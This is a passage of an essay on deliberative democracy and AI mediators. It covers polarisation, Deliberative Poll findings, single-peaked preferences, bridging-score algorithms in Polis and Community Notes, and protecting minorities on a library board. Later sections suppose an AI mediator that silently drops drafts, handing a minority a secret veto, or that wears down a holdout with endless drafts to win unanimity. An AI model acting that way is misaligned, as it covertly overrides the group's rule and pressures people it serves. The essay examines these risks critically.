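The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects discussion to have nearly the opposite effect. Under his "law of group polarization", a group tends to end up further in the direction it already leaned. Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes. The first is an unbalanced pool of arguments. If four of five library board members favour Sunday opening, most of the arguments anyone hears will favour it too. The second is social comparison, in which members notice where the others stand and adjust their positions to fit in.

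Deliberative Polls seem designed to prevent both one-sided discussion and pressure to conform. The briefing and the moderator supply arguments the group might not have produced, and the confidential questionnaire gives members less reason to go along with the group. Fishkin and colleagues also expect people to reason more carefully when they have to explain their views to others and think those views will matter. Partisans who have mostly heard one side then have the most to learn from the other.

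But the two camps are partly measuring different things. For Fishkin and colleagues, polarisation falls when Democrats and Republicans move closer together. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use the word more as Sunstein does, to mean that a group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. They distinguish this from homogenisation, in which members' views become more alike, whatever happens to the average.

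In Dallas, the parties apparently came closer together on DACA and low-skilled visas while the room as a whole moved further the way it already leaned. The simple average of the two parties' support ratings rose from 6.7 to 7.7 for DACA and from 5.9 to 7.3 for low-skilled visas. On the Green New Deal, the parties drifted slightly apart while the average moved back towards the middle.

These figures show why "deliberation reduces polarisation" is too simple, but they don't confirm Sunstein's theory. They leave out independents and cover the whole event, while his theory is about what happens inside each small group. Participants may also have moved because one side had better arguments. On refugees, the average began almost exactly in the middle, at 5.2, and ended at 3.6, so discussion had hardly any initial lean to amplify.

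*Beyond Polarization* offers some evidence on homogenisation. Among people who deliberated, opinions became less spread out on 40 of 44 questions and more spread out on the other four. That count alone doesn't show that deliberation narrowed opinions, because the controls' opinions became more spread out on only one question. Comparing larger changes is more informative. The spread shrank by more than a tenth on 45% of questions for the deliberators and 14% for the controls.

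It is harder to tell which part of the method causes its effects, because America in One Room compared people who got all of it (briefing, moderators, experts, mixed groups and no verdict) with people who got none of it. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies in which information alone changed few opinions, so the briefing probably isn't enough by itself. The moderators don't seem to have pushed people, since over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

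None of this evidence isolates the effect of having no verdict. Citizens' assemblies also use random selection, briefings and moderators, and they end in a recommendation, but they differ from Deliberative Polls in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Experiments with human groups have found that the decision rule affects how people talk, so removing the decision altogether probably does too. To test this, a researcher could give every group the same briefing and moderators but tell only half of the groups that they must agree on a recommendation.

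### Agreeing about what the dispute is

Deliberation may help majority rule work even when it doesn't bring people to the same answer. Suppose a library committee of three is choosing between no Sunday opening, a half day and a full day.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | closed | half day | full day |
| Milo | half day | full day | closed |
| Nora | full day | closed | half day |

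Lena and Nora prefer closing to a half day. Lena and Milo prefer a half day to a full day. Milo and Nora prefer a full day to closing. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, although each member's ranking is consistent.

Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the committee first votes between closing and a half day, closing wins and then loses to a full day. If it starts with the half day against the full day, the half day wins and then loses to closing. If it starts with the full day against closing, the full day wins and then loses to the half day.

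The cycle depends on Nora's ranking. The three options have a natural order by hours, and Lena and Milo each like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences like these are called single-peaked. Nora's aren't single-peaked, because she ranks the middle option last. Perhaps she thinks a half day costs nearly as much to staff as a full day and serves far fewer people.

Now suppose the committee learns that a half day would cost only half as much, and Nora moves it up to second place. The half day then beats closing, with votes from Milo and Nora, and beats the full day, with votes from Lena and Milo. This removes the cycle, so the half day wins whatever the order of voting. The three members keep their first choices, which all differ, but they now see the dispute as one about how many hours to open.

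This works for any odd number of members and any number of options. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same order, the favourite of the median member (the one with equally many members on either side) beats every other option. If the group also always picks that favourite, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem no longer applies, and nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking. Lena can't pull the result towards closing by exaggerating, because she is already on that side of Milo.

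List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation moves real groups towards such an order. They call agreement on the dimension of a dispute "meta-agreement", and describe how it could develop in a discussion of energy. People first notice that the choice is largely between cheap and clean. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it.

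The researchers used nine Deliberative Polls, covering 13 issues, in which people had ranked three to five options. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order of options. In the library example, that share rises from two thirds to 100% when Nora changes her ranking.

It rose by 10 percentage points on average. The change depended on how familiar the issue was and how much people knew by the end. The last two columns cover the ten issues for which the questionnaires tested knowledge.

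| Issues | Share fitting one order before | Change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 little-discussed issues | 49% | +14 | +21 | +13 |
| 3 moderately familiar issues | 31% | +12 | +13 | +10 |
| 3 prominent issues | 75% | −1 | +8 | −11 |

The prominent issues were the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut. List and colleagues had expected less change on these issues because people had already talked about them at home. The 75% is not far above chance, though. Each issue had only three options, so about two thirds of people would fit some order even if their rankings were random.

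The share rose most, from 52% to 80%, on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had an obvious order for people to discover. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. The change on tax revenue came largely or entirely while each half was discussing it, which suggests that the discussion caused the change.

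People did not generally come to agree on the answer. First choices became more concentrated on four of the 13 issues and less concentrated on the other nine. In one poll about electricity in Texas, the leading option fell from 72% of first choices to 35%, while the share of people fitting a single order rose from 37% to 50%.

This may add little protection against cycles. On all 13 issues, one option could already beat or tie every other before anyone deliberated, so there was no cycle to remove. Deliberation did change which option could do so on eight of the issues. The more practical benefit is probably that members who dislike a majority's choice, as Lena may dislike the half day, can accept it more easily when they see it as the middle of a range.

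Under unanimity rule, a shared dimension doesn't produce a decision in the same way. If the library is now closed on Sundays, Lena will veto both the half day and the full day, even if everyone understands the question. The committee will at least know that she objects to the hours themselves and that better wording won't help.

Describing a dispute along one shared dimension can also leave out a relevant concern. Nora's original ranking made sense if the question was value for money. If a mediator described the dispute to the committee as "how many hours should we open?", she would look confused and might drop a good point about cost. Rankings that fit a shared dimension also don't prove that people understand one another. List and colleagues acknowledge that people could produce such rankings just by copying the positions of politicians they trust, though the larger gains among the better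 informed suggest that copying wasn't the only cause.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares people's views on the relevant considerations with their preferences about what to do. Two people can disagree sharply and still score well, as long as they share an understanding of how the considerations lead to preferences. If Lena and Nora both accept that the choice depends on how much a free Sunday matters compared with access for working parents, and each prefers the option that follows from her own answer, they understand their disagreement. A group can also agree on a conclusion but score badly because its members have unrelated reasons for it. The index could help test a mediator that isn't trying to produce agreement.

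### AI that helps people talk or think

Some AI systems support deliberation without drafting anything for the group to approve. The automated moderator on Stanford's online platform manages speaking turns and keeps the discussion moving. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used the platform to discuss AI agents, according to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*. They were wary of agents handling medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same findings.

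Neither account compares the automated moderator with human ones. The forums that Stanford ran for Meta give indirect evidence, because they used the same platform. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers one with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls who only took the surveys. Opinions in these forums moved closer together more often than the controls' did, so deliberation can evidently have some of its usual effects without a human moderator. But the controls also had no briefing or experts, and the team that built the platform helped write the report. A direct test would randomly assign groups to software or a trained human moderator and keep everything else the same. Software can measure speaking time exactly, but it may be worse than a person at noticing that nobody has made the case against a proposal.

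Another option is to help people before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, report a randomised experiment with 1,173 people in the United States. Each read a short introduction to one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

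- talking to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason;
- answering similar questions in writing, alone;
- watching an unrelated video.

They then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three. The members of each group had prepared in the same way, and nobody asked them to reach agreement.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, on which messages score higher for giving reasons, respecting other people and their arguments, and looking for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone, which did not do detectably better than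 the video groups.

The gain over the video came from groups whose members had started on opposite sides, where it was 0.38. Li and colleagues found no difference in groups that were all on one side, but there were only 88 such groups across the three conditions, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The same language model, Gemma 4 31B, acted as the chatbot and scored the messages, so its scores may have been biased towards messages that reflected the kind of thinking it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with a different model's and had people review 108 messages, and both checks supported the scores. It would still be reassuring to have human judges score whole discussions without knowing how each group had prepared.

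People who reflected alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than those who watched the video, which may be a healthy correction, but they also took slightly more extreme positions. People who talked to the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents than those who reflected alone, and a better grasp of opponents' reasons than either other group. These differences were small, around 0.15 standard deviations, and most had faded by the end of the discussion.

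Before the discussion, 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same directions. The chatbot therefore seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway, rather than steered people toward different views.

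The two members furthest apart in each group also moved closer together during the discussion, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after reflecting alone and 0.56 after the chatbot. The differences between these figures may be due to chance. But opinions converged in all three conditions, as they did after the Habermas Machine's mediation, although these groups had no group statement to endorse.

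## Whether a mediator should protect minorities from the decision rule

Nobody needs protection from the result of a Deliberative Poll, because it isn't binding. The library board's vote does bind all five members, including those who opposed it, and it affects staff and residents who had no vote. An AI mediator could word its draft to soften the effect on the losing side, but whether it should depends partly on what kind of minority that side is.

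### Four kinds of minority

Hugo votes against a new carpet and loses four to one. The next month he wins a vote on something else. He has no complaint against the rule, since he will sometimes lose under any system that settles disputes by counting votes.

Jon and Kim lose to the same three colleagues nearly every time. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas treats a majority decision as a pause in an argument, which the losers can accept because they may reopen it later and win. Hugo can accept the carpet on those terms, but Jon and Kim can't accept their losses if nothing they say ever changes a vote. On Rae's assumptions, a member of a five-person board loses 5 votes in 16 on average, so the chance of losing five in a row is about 1 in 340. A mediator that handles a single question can't distinguish a persistent loser like Jon from an occasional one like Hugo, because it would need a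 record of past votes to do so.

Some members have more to lose than others. Opening on Sundays may be a small convenience for three members while depriving a fourth of the only day she spends with her children, yet her vote counts the same as theirs.

A proposal may also affect somebody's rights, for example by making residents' borrowing records public. Whether it does doesn't depend on how many people object or how strongly they feel. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that basic liberties and opportunities limit what a majority may decide, however well it has deliberated.

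The same person can belong to several of these minorities at once. A unanimity rule gives each board member a veto, which helps only in some cases.

| Minority | A veto protects them | A veto does not protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Loses one vote | Hugo can block the carpet, though he hardly needs to | Hugo wants new lighting and one colleague refuses |
| Loses nearly every vote | Jon and Kim can stop cuts to the branch they use | Jon and Kim want their branch repaired and one colleague refuses |
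| Has more at stake | A member can refuse to give up her Sundays | A librarian who would have to work on Sundays has no seat on the board |
| Has rights at stake | A member can keep borrowing records private | A reader who uses a wheelchair can't get in, and one member refuses to pay for a ramp |

### What a veto leaves in place

A veto can only block changes. It protects a member whom a change would hurt, but it protects a member who benefits from an unfair arrangement just as well.

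The status quo may also get worse while nobody votes to change it. Suppose the board needs unanimity to raise a budget of £100,000, and prices rise by 3% a year. After five years, the same £100,000 buys about 14% less. A member who wants a smaller library can get one by refusing every increase, without ever proposing a cut.

Delay harms the people whom the status quo serves badly. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States replaced its system for allocating donated kidneys after complaints that it treated some patients unfairly. The consultation won wide praise, but it took 20 years. The delay did not require a veto, and it still harmed patients waiting under the old system.

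A veto's bias toward the status quo has some justification, because people plan around existing arrangements. A librarian who took the job because it left Sundays free has a better claim to keeping that arrangement than a resident has to changing it. But a veto protects the status quo even when nobody has such a claim.

### Scores that count groups as well as people

A mediator can give a small group more influence without giving every member a veto. It can rank statements by a cross-group score, which is high only when a statement has support in each opinion group.

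Polis uses one, after sorting participants into groups by how they voted on one another's statements. The formula, from the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together. For a group in which *A* people agree out of *V* who voted, the estimate is:

(*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2)

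The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and pull it towards one half when few have. Suppose 100 residents, split into groups of 80 and 20, all vote on two statements.

| Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

A head count favours the statement with 78% support, but the Polis score strongly favours the other one because the small group's opposition lowers the product. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, because it wants a statement with 70% to 80% support in every group to beat one that a couple of large groups push through.

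Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product of the rates. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods reward different patterns of support. For example, two statements might each have 40 supporters among the 100 residents, one with 20 in each group and the other with 32 in the large group and 8 in the small one. Polis gives the evenly split statement 0.24 and the proportional one 0.16. Remesh reverses the order, giving them 25% and 40%. For a given number of supporters, the Polis score is highest when each group supplies the same number, so a member of a small group counts for more. In the 56-and-14 case, one more supporter from the small group would raise the score nearly four times as much as one from the large group.

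Neither statement with 40 supporters would win a majority vote. A cross-group score measures how widely support spreads, so a designer has to check separately whether a draft will pass.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose 20 of the residents use wheelchairs, 16 of them in the large group and 4 in the small one. All 20 oppose a plan to spend the ramp money on Sunday opening, and the other 80 residents support it. The plan scores 65/82 × 17/22, or 0.61, which is higher than either statement in the table. The score protects minorities that show up as a group in the voting data, but the wheelchair users are split between the two groups.

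Blair and colleagues propose replacing the fixed set of groups with a separate division for each statement, between the people who approve it and those who don't. Their method checks how well the statement under review does on both sides of each division, then averages the results. If one of the statements were about wheelchair access, the 20 residents would now appear as a side. But if it were the only one of 50 statements about access, that division would make up about a fiftieth of the score.

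They also leave open how the formula should treat united and scattered opposition. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, 30 from each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 opponents are in the larger group, and the product of the two groups' approval rates is 0.43. If the groups have 50 members each, the opponents split evenly and the product is 0.36. In this example, the formula penalizes united opposition less than scattered opposition. Some voting theorists would want the reverse, because they think a large group with a shared complaint should be able to block a proposal.

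On a board of five, the method hardly works. If the software puts Kim in a group of one, a draft that everybody approves scores only 5/6 × 2/3, or about 0.56, because one vote is weak evidence of a group's view.

Critics have a broader worry about ranking statements this way. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus leaves somebody out, and that a democracy should let opponents fight out their conflicts openly as legitimate adversaries. A statement can get a high cross-group score by avoiding the subject people are fighting about. *Computing Consensus (2026)* argues that the technologists behind Polis produce their own idea of democracy while claiming to save it. The Computational Democracy Project's own guide covers the danger of "engineering false consensus".

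### What Community Notes holds back

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working example of this kind of rule. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, explain the model behind this. It turns each rating into a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict it as:

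baseline + note's general helpfulness + rater's leniency + (note's position × rater's position)

The software works out these quantities from the ratings alone. Positions lie on a single line, which in the United States closely matches the left-right political spectrum. The product at the end is positive when the note and the rater are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

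In a simplified case, the baseline is 0.5, no rater is especially lenient, and raters sit at either −1 or +1. If everyone at +1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, a note position of 0.5 fully explains the ratings, so the note's general helpfulness is 0, even if 90 of its 100 raters are at +1. If both sides rate a note 1, its position is 0 and its general helpfulness is 0.5. X displays the notes that score highest on general helpfulness.

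An earlier version of the system used majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation (2026)* reports that polarisation among contributors and their notes fell after X replaced that rule. If so, people may write differently when they know they need the other side's support.

The drawback is that most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, X displayed 12%, rejected 3% as unhelpful and left 85% without a verdict. Notes about elections did worse than others written at the same time.

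| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, which have no party behind them, reached 39%.

Many notes lack a verdict because too few people have rated them, rather than because the two sides disagreed. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, separates these cases for AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026. About 22,500 of the 31,464 notes were still waiting for a verdict, and 7,040 of those needed more ratings. A filter for lopsided support held back the rest, about two thirds of the waiting notes. This filter can stop a note that most of its raters liked.

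Better drafting seems to help. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, and the gap was wider on politics (15.8% versus 5.7%). Raters were also less likely to reject AI notes for bias or speculation. However, AI and human writers chose which posts to write notes on, so part of the gap may come from differences in topic.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case in which wording couldn't get the notes displayed. An automated news feed updated one candidate's total a minute after the others, so a screenshot seemed to show that the candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870. Contributors wrote 60 notes on posts making the claim, and 51 of them correctly debunked it. AI bots wrote 13 of the notes. X displayed none of the 60, although they had plenty of ratings.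 DiResta concludes that "party-line disagreement can become a veto on a basic factcheck".

The rule is a veto and, like most vetoes, it favours the status quo, which in this case was a false post with no note under it. It also held back eight notes defending the false claim, so it didn't block only corrections, but it isn't suited to questions of fact. A lack of support on one side is a good reason not to call a statement about what a group wants common ground, but a mediator has no reason to leave out the visitor figures for Sunday opening because one side dislikes them.

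A rule that gives each side a say does not benefit only vulnerable people, because it gives the most influence to whoever participates most on each side. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, re-ran X's published algorithm without its ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes on display, 4,587 disappeared. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest. In simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes.

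### Three views of the mediator's job

One view is that a mediator should behave the same way under every decision rule.

1. The decision rule settles how much power each member has.
2. A mediator that favours some members because of the rule changes that balance of power.
3. Nobody has authorised the mediator to do so.

Professional standards for human mediators give this view some support. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Bar Association and two other American bodies adopted in 2005, require mediators to be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice.

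The argument's weak point is its assumption that a constant method doesn't affect the balance of power. A mediator that always picks the draft with the highest average rating does more for a member who can veto it than for a member who can't. A defender can reply that impartiality concerns how the mediator treats people, not who wins, so it should ask everyone the same questions and give everyone the same chance to correct it. That seems right for collecting opinions and describing a disagreement, but it doesn't help much when the mediator must choose one of 16 drafts to show, because every way of choosing suits some members better than others.

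Another view is that the mediator should look for the proposal most likely to pass.

1. The group wants help in reaching a decision.
2. A draft that fails wastes the group's time and leaves the status quo in place.
3. The decision rule determines whose approval a draft needs.

This approach is attractive because it takes the group's rule seriously and a designer can measure its success. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, describes a system with a similar aim. The system searches for rewordings of a policy that raise predicted agreement and reduce disagreement between groups, while keeping the policy's intent. The selected rewording raised simulated agreement, but the thesis treats this as a screening result because the simulation matched real opinion poorly.

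One objection is that under majority rule, the mediator would write for three of the five members and ignore the other two. A defender can answer that a mediator has reason to seek wider support when it is uncertain how members will vote. If members decide independently, a draft that three members are each 95% likely to approve and the other two are sure to refuse passes 86% of the time. A compromise that all five are each 80% likely to approve passes 94% of the time. But if the mediator is 99% sure of each of the three supporters, the first draft passes 97% of the time, more often than the compromise. This protection for the minority therefore depends on the mediator's uncertainty and shrinks as its predictions improve.

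Some failed drafts are also probably not a waste, because voters should reject a proposal that is worse than the status quo.

The remaining view is that a mediator should offset the known weakness of whatever rule the group uses.

1. Under majority rule, a group can ignore members whose votes it doesn't need. Under unanimity, one member can keep a bad status quo in place.
2. A mediator can reduce these problems through what it drafts, without changing anyone's vote.
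3. People who accept a rule don't thereby accept its weaknesses.

The last premise is the problem, since members often choose a rule because it limits someone else's power. A board may have adopted majority rule because two members used to block everything. A member may have joined a group only because its unanimity rule let her refuse. We have to look at particular cases to find out whether the mediator would be correcting the rule or defeating its purpose.

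### Extra weight for a minority under majority rule

In the Sunday opening example, Gita, Hugo and Ines would pass draft A, which proposes opening every Sunday, over the objections of Jon and Kim. Draft C, which proposes opening on alternate Sundays, would also pass, with only Kim opposed.

The case for steering the board towards C is strong. Each of the three supporters loses one point on the seven-point scale, and Jon goes from opponent to supporter. Gutmann and Thompson ask citizens to economise on moral disagreement by looking for the justification of their own position that requires the least rejection of their opponents' positions. C comes close to that. Tessler and colleagues apply the idea to AI mediators, which they think could narrow a dispute to the points that really divide people.

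But suppose the mediator gets there by discarding any draft that lacks support in both camps. Then A never reaches the board. Two members have blocked a proposal that three members wanted and could have passed, without even having to vote against it. This gives the two a veto they don't have under the board's rule, and the majority can't object to it because nobody knows it exists.

The mediator could show A and C together and point out what Jon and Kim would lose under each. The three supporters can still choose A. If they do, the minority has had a fair hearing and lost, which majority rule allows. A fair hearing is enough protection in the case of Hugo's carpet.

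It may not be enough for the other minorities, but extra weight in the text isn't always the remedy. Jon and Kim's main complaint is that they lose on every question, so they care less about a slightly better deal on Sundays than about winning outright on something that matters to them, such as repairs to their branch. A mediator that sees only one question can't offer that. Extra weight may also be unsuitable for people whose rights are at stake, because it moves a text towards a compromise, and publishing even half the borrowing records would breach privacy. Those residents need a limit on what the board can do, which usually comes from a law or a right of appeal and shouldn't depend on how the mediator words its drafts.

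A minority can also be powerful. Suppose the two outnumbered members own the buildings on either side of the library and oppose an extension that would block their view. A mediator that considers only how many people hold an opinion would give them the same help as two members who have lost every vote for years. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to "amplify marginalized voices" and not to pressure people towards particular conclusions. A mediator can follow both principles when it helps a quiet member explain an objection, but the principles conflict when it changes the proposal on that member's behalf. To follow the first principle, somebody also has to decide who is marginalised, because the software can't determine that from a list of opinions.

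If the board thinks majority rule treats some members badly, it could change the rule openly. Simmons describes two voting methods that rely partly on chance. One uses automatic bargaining, and in the other people commit to approving a compromise if others do too. In theory and in simulations, majorities couldn't consistently suppress minorities under either method, and supporters of the status quo couldn't block decisions. A board may dislike leaving decisions partly to chance, but its members would know how much power each of them had.

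### Getting past a refusal under unanimity

Now suppose the board needs every vote, and only Kim refuses. In one version, the proposal is a ramp for wheelchair users, and Kim will agree only if the board names the reading room after her father. In another, the proposal is to open on Sundays with board members taking turns on duty, and Kim spends Sundays caring for her ill father.

The vote count is the same whether Kim is refusing the ramp or refusing to give up her Sundays, so the mediator can't use it to decide whether to help the board get past her refusal. Getting past her refusal of the ramp would end a deadlock that shuts other people out of a public building, but persuading her to give up her Sundays would talk her out of a right that unanimity exists to protect.

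The more important difference is who is harmed if the board does nothing, not that Kim asked for something in return. Trades can leave everyone better off, and a member who wants a new van for her branch isn't doing anything wrong. But if the ramp proposal fails, wheelchair users without a vote continue to be harmed by a decision they can't influence, whereas residents who don't get Sunday opening lose only a convenience they never had. The kind of minority therefore matters under unanimity too, where the person holding the veto and the person who needs protecting may be on opposite sides.

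Even a good cause doesn't justify every way of securing agreement. For Habermas, an agreement counts only if people reach it through reasons rather than pressure, and persistence can be a form of pressure. Suppose each new draft has a 10% chance of wearing Kim down, whatever it contains. After ten drafts, there is about a 65% chance that she has given in. Software can keep producing drafts indefinitely, so a mediator that aims only for a unanimous vote could wear down objectors without improving the proposal.

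The Model Standards require human mediators to respect self-determination, meaning that each party comes to a voluntary decision and makes free and informed choices. They also warn mediators not to undermine it to raise their settlement rate. A similar problem arises when a language model is trained on how often people endorse its statements, because that measure closely resembles a settlement rate.

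A supporter of offsetting can answer that a mediator also pressures people by doing nothing. If it stops at Kim's first refusal, everyone who needs the ramp has to live with her decision. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the mediator should try to change the proposal instead of wearing Kim down.

A time limit shows how that can work. If Kim agrees to permanent Sunday opening, she gives up her veto for good, because the board would need all five votes to close again. She has reason to refuse even if she thinks it might turn out well. If the proposal is instead a three-month trial that lapses unless all five members renew it, she gets her veto back when the trial ends. She risks much less by saying yes, and nobody has pressed her to. The supporters take on the risk instead, since any member can end the scheme by not voting to renew it. A mediator that adds a time limit changes what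 the status quo will be, and therefore who benefits from the veto, so it needs to explain that to both sides.

### Who chooses the aim

Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy an AI mediator. Whoever does will usually choose its aim as well, and each candidate has a drawback. The company that makes the software must ship it with a default setting, which many boards will probably never change. The chair could choose instead, but often belongs to the majority. An outside body, such as the council that funds the library, may know too little about the board's history to tell a persistent loser from an occasional one.

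The members have the best claim to choose the mediator's aim, because they will live under the decisions. But they need a rule for making that choice, and the rule raises the same problem. Under majority rule, Gita, Hugo and Ines can pick a mediator that stops once it finds three votes, and under unanimity, Jon can refuse every mediator except one that favours him. It helps to choose before anyone knows what the first dispute will be about, as Buchanan and Tullock supposed people would choose a voting rule. But it is too late for that on a board where the same two members already expect to lose. An outside body might then do better to set a minimum protection that the majority can't vote away, such as a guarantee that every member's objection reaches the group.

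Members have a strong claim to know the mediator's aim, whoever sets it. The Model Standards protect self-determination in the process as well as the outcome, and nobody can make an informed choice about a process whose purpose is secret. The argument for secrecy is that people will exploit what they know, for example by pretending to be outnumbered if the mediator gives outnumbered members extra weight.

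Community Notes is a useful test of that argument, because X publishes the algorithm along with the notes and ratings. Publication may well help people who want to game the system. It also let Nudo and colleagues find how much depends on ten raters, and let Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measure how the system affects notes about elections. Without the data, X's users would have had to trust that the system was fair.

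A library board needs to know what the mediator is trying to achieve, whether it gives anybody extra weight, and which drafts it set aside for that reason, but it doesn't need the source code. Members also need a way to overrule the mediator because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works. If Gita learns that the mediator dropped draft A because Jon and Kim opposed it, she can ask for a vote on A. Otherwise, she will reasonably assume that alternate Sundays were the most the board could agree on.
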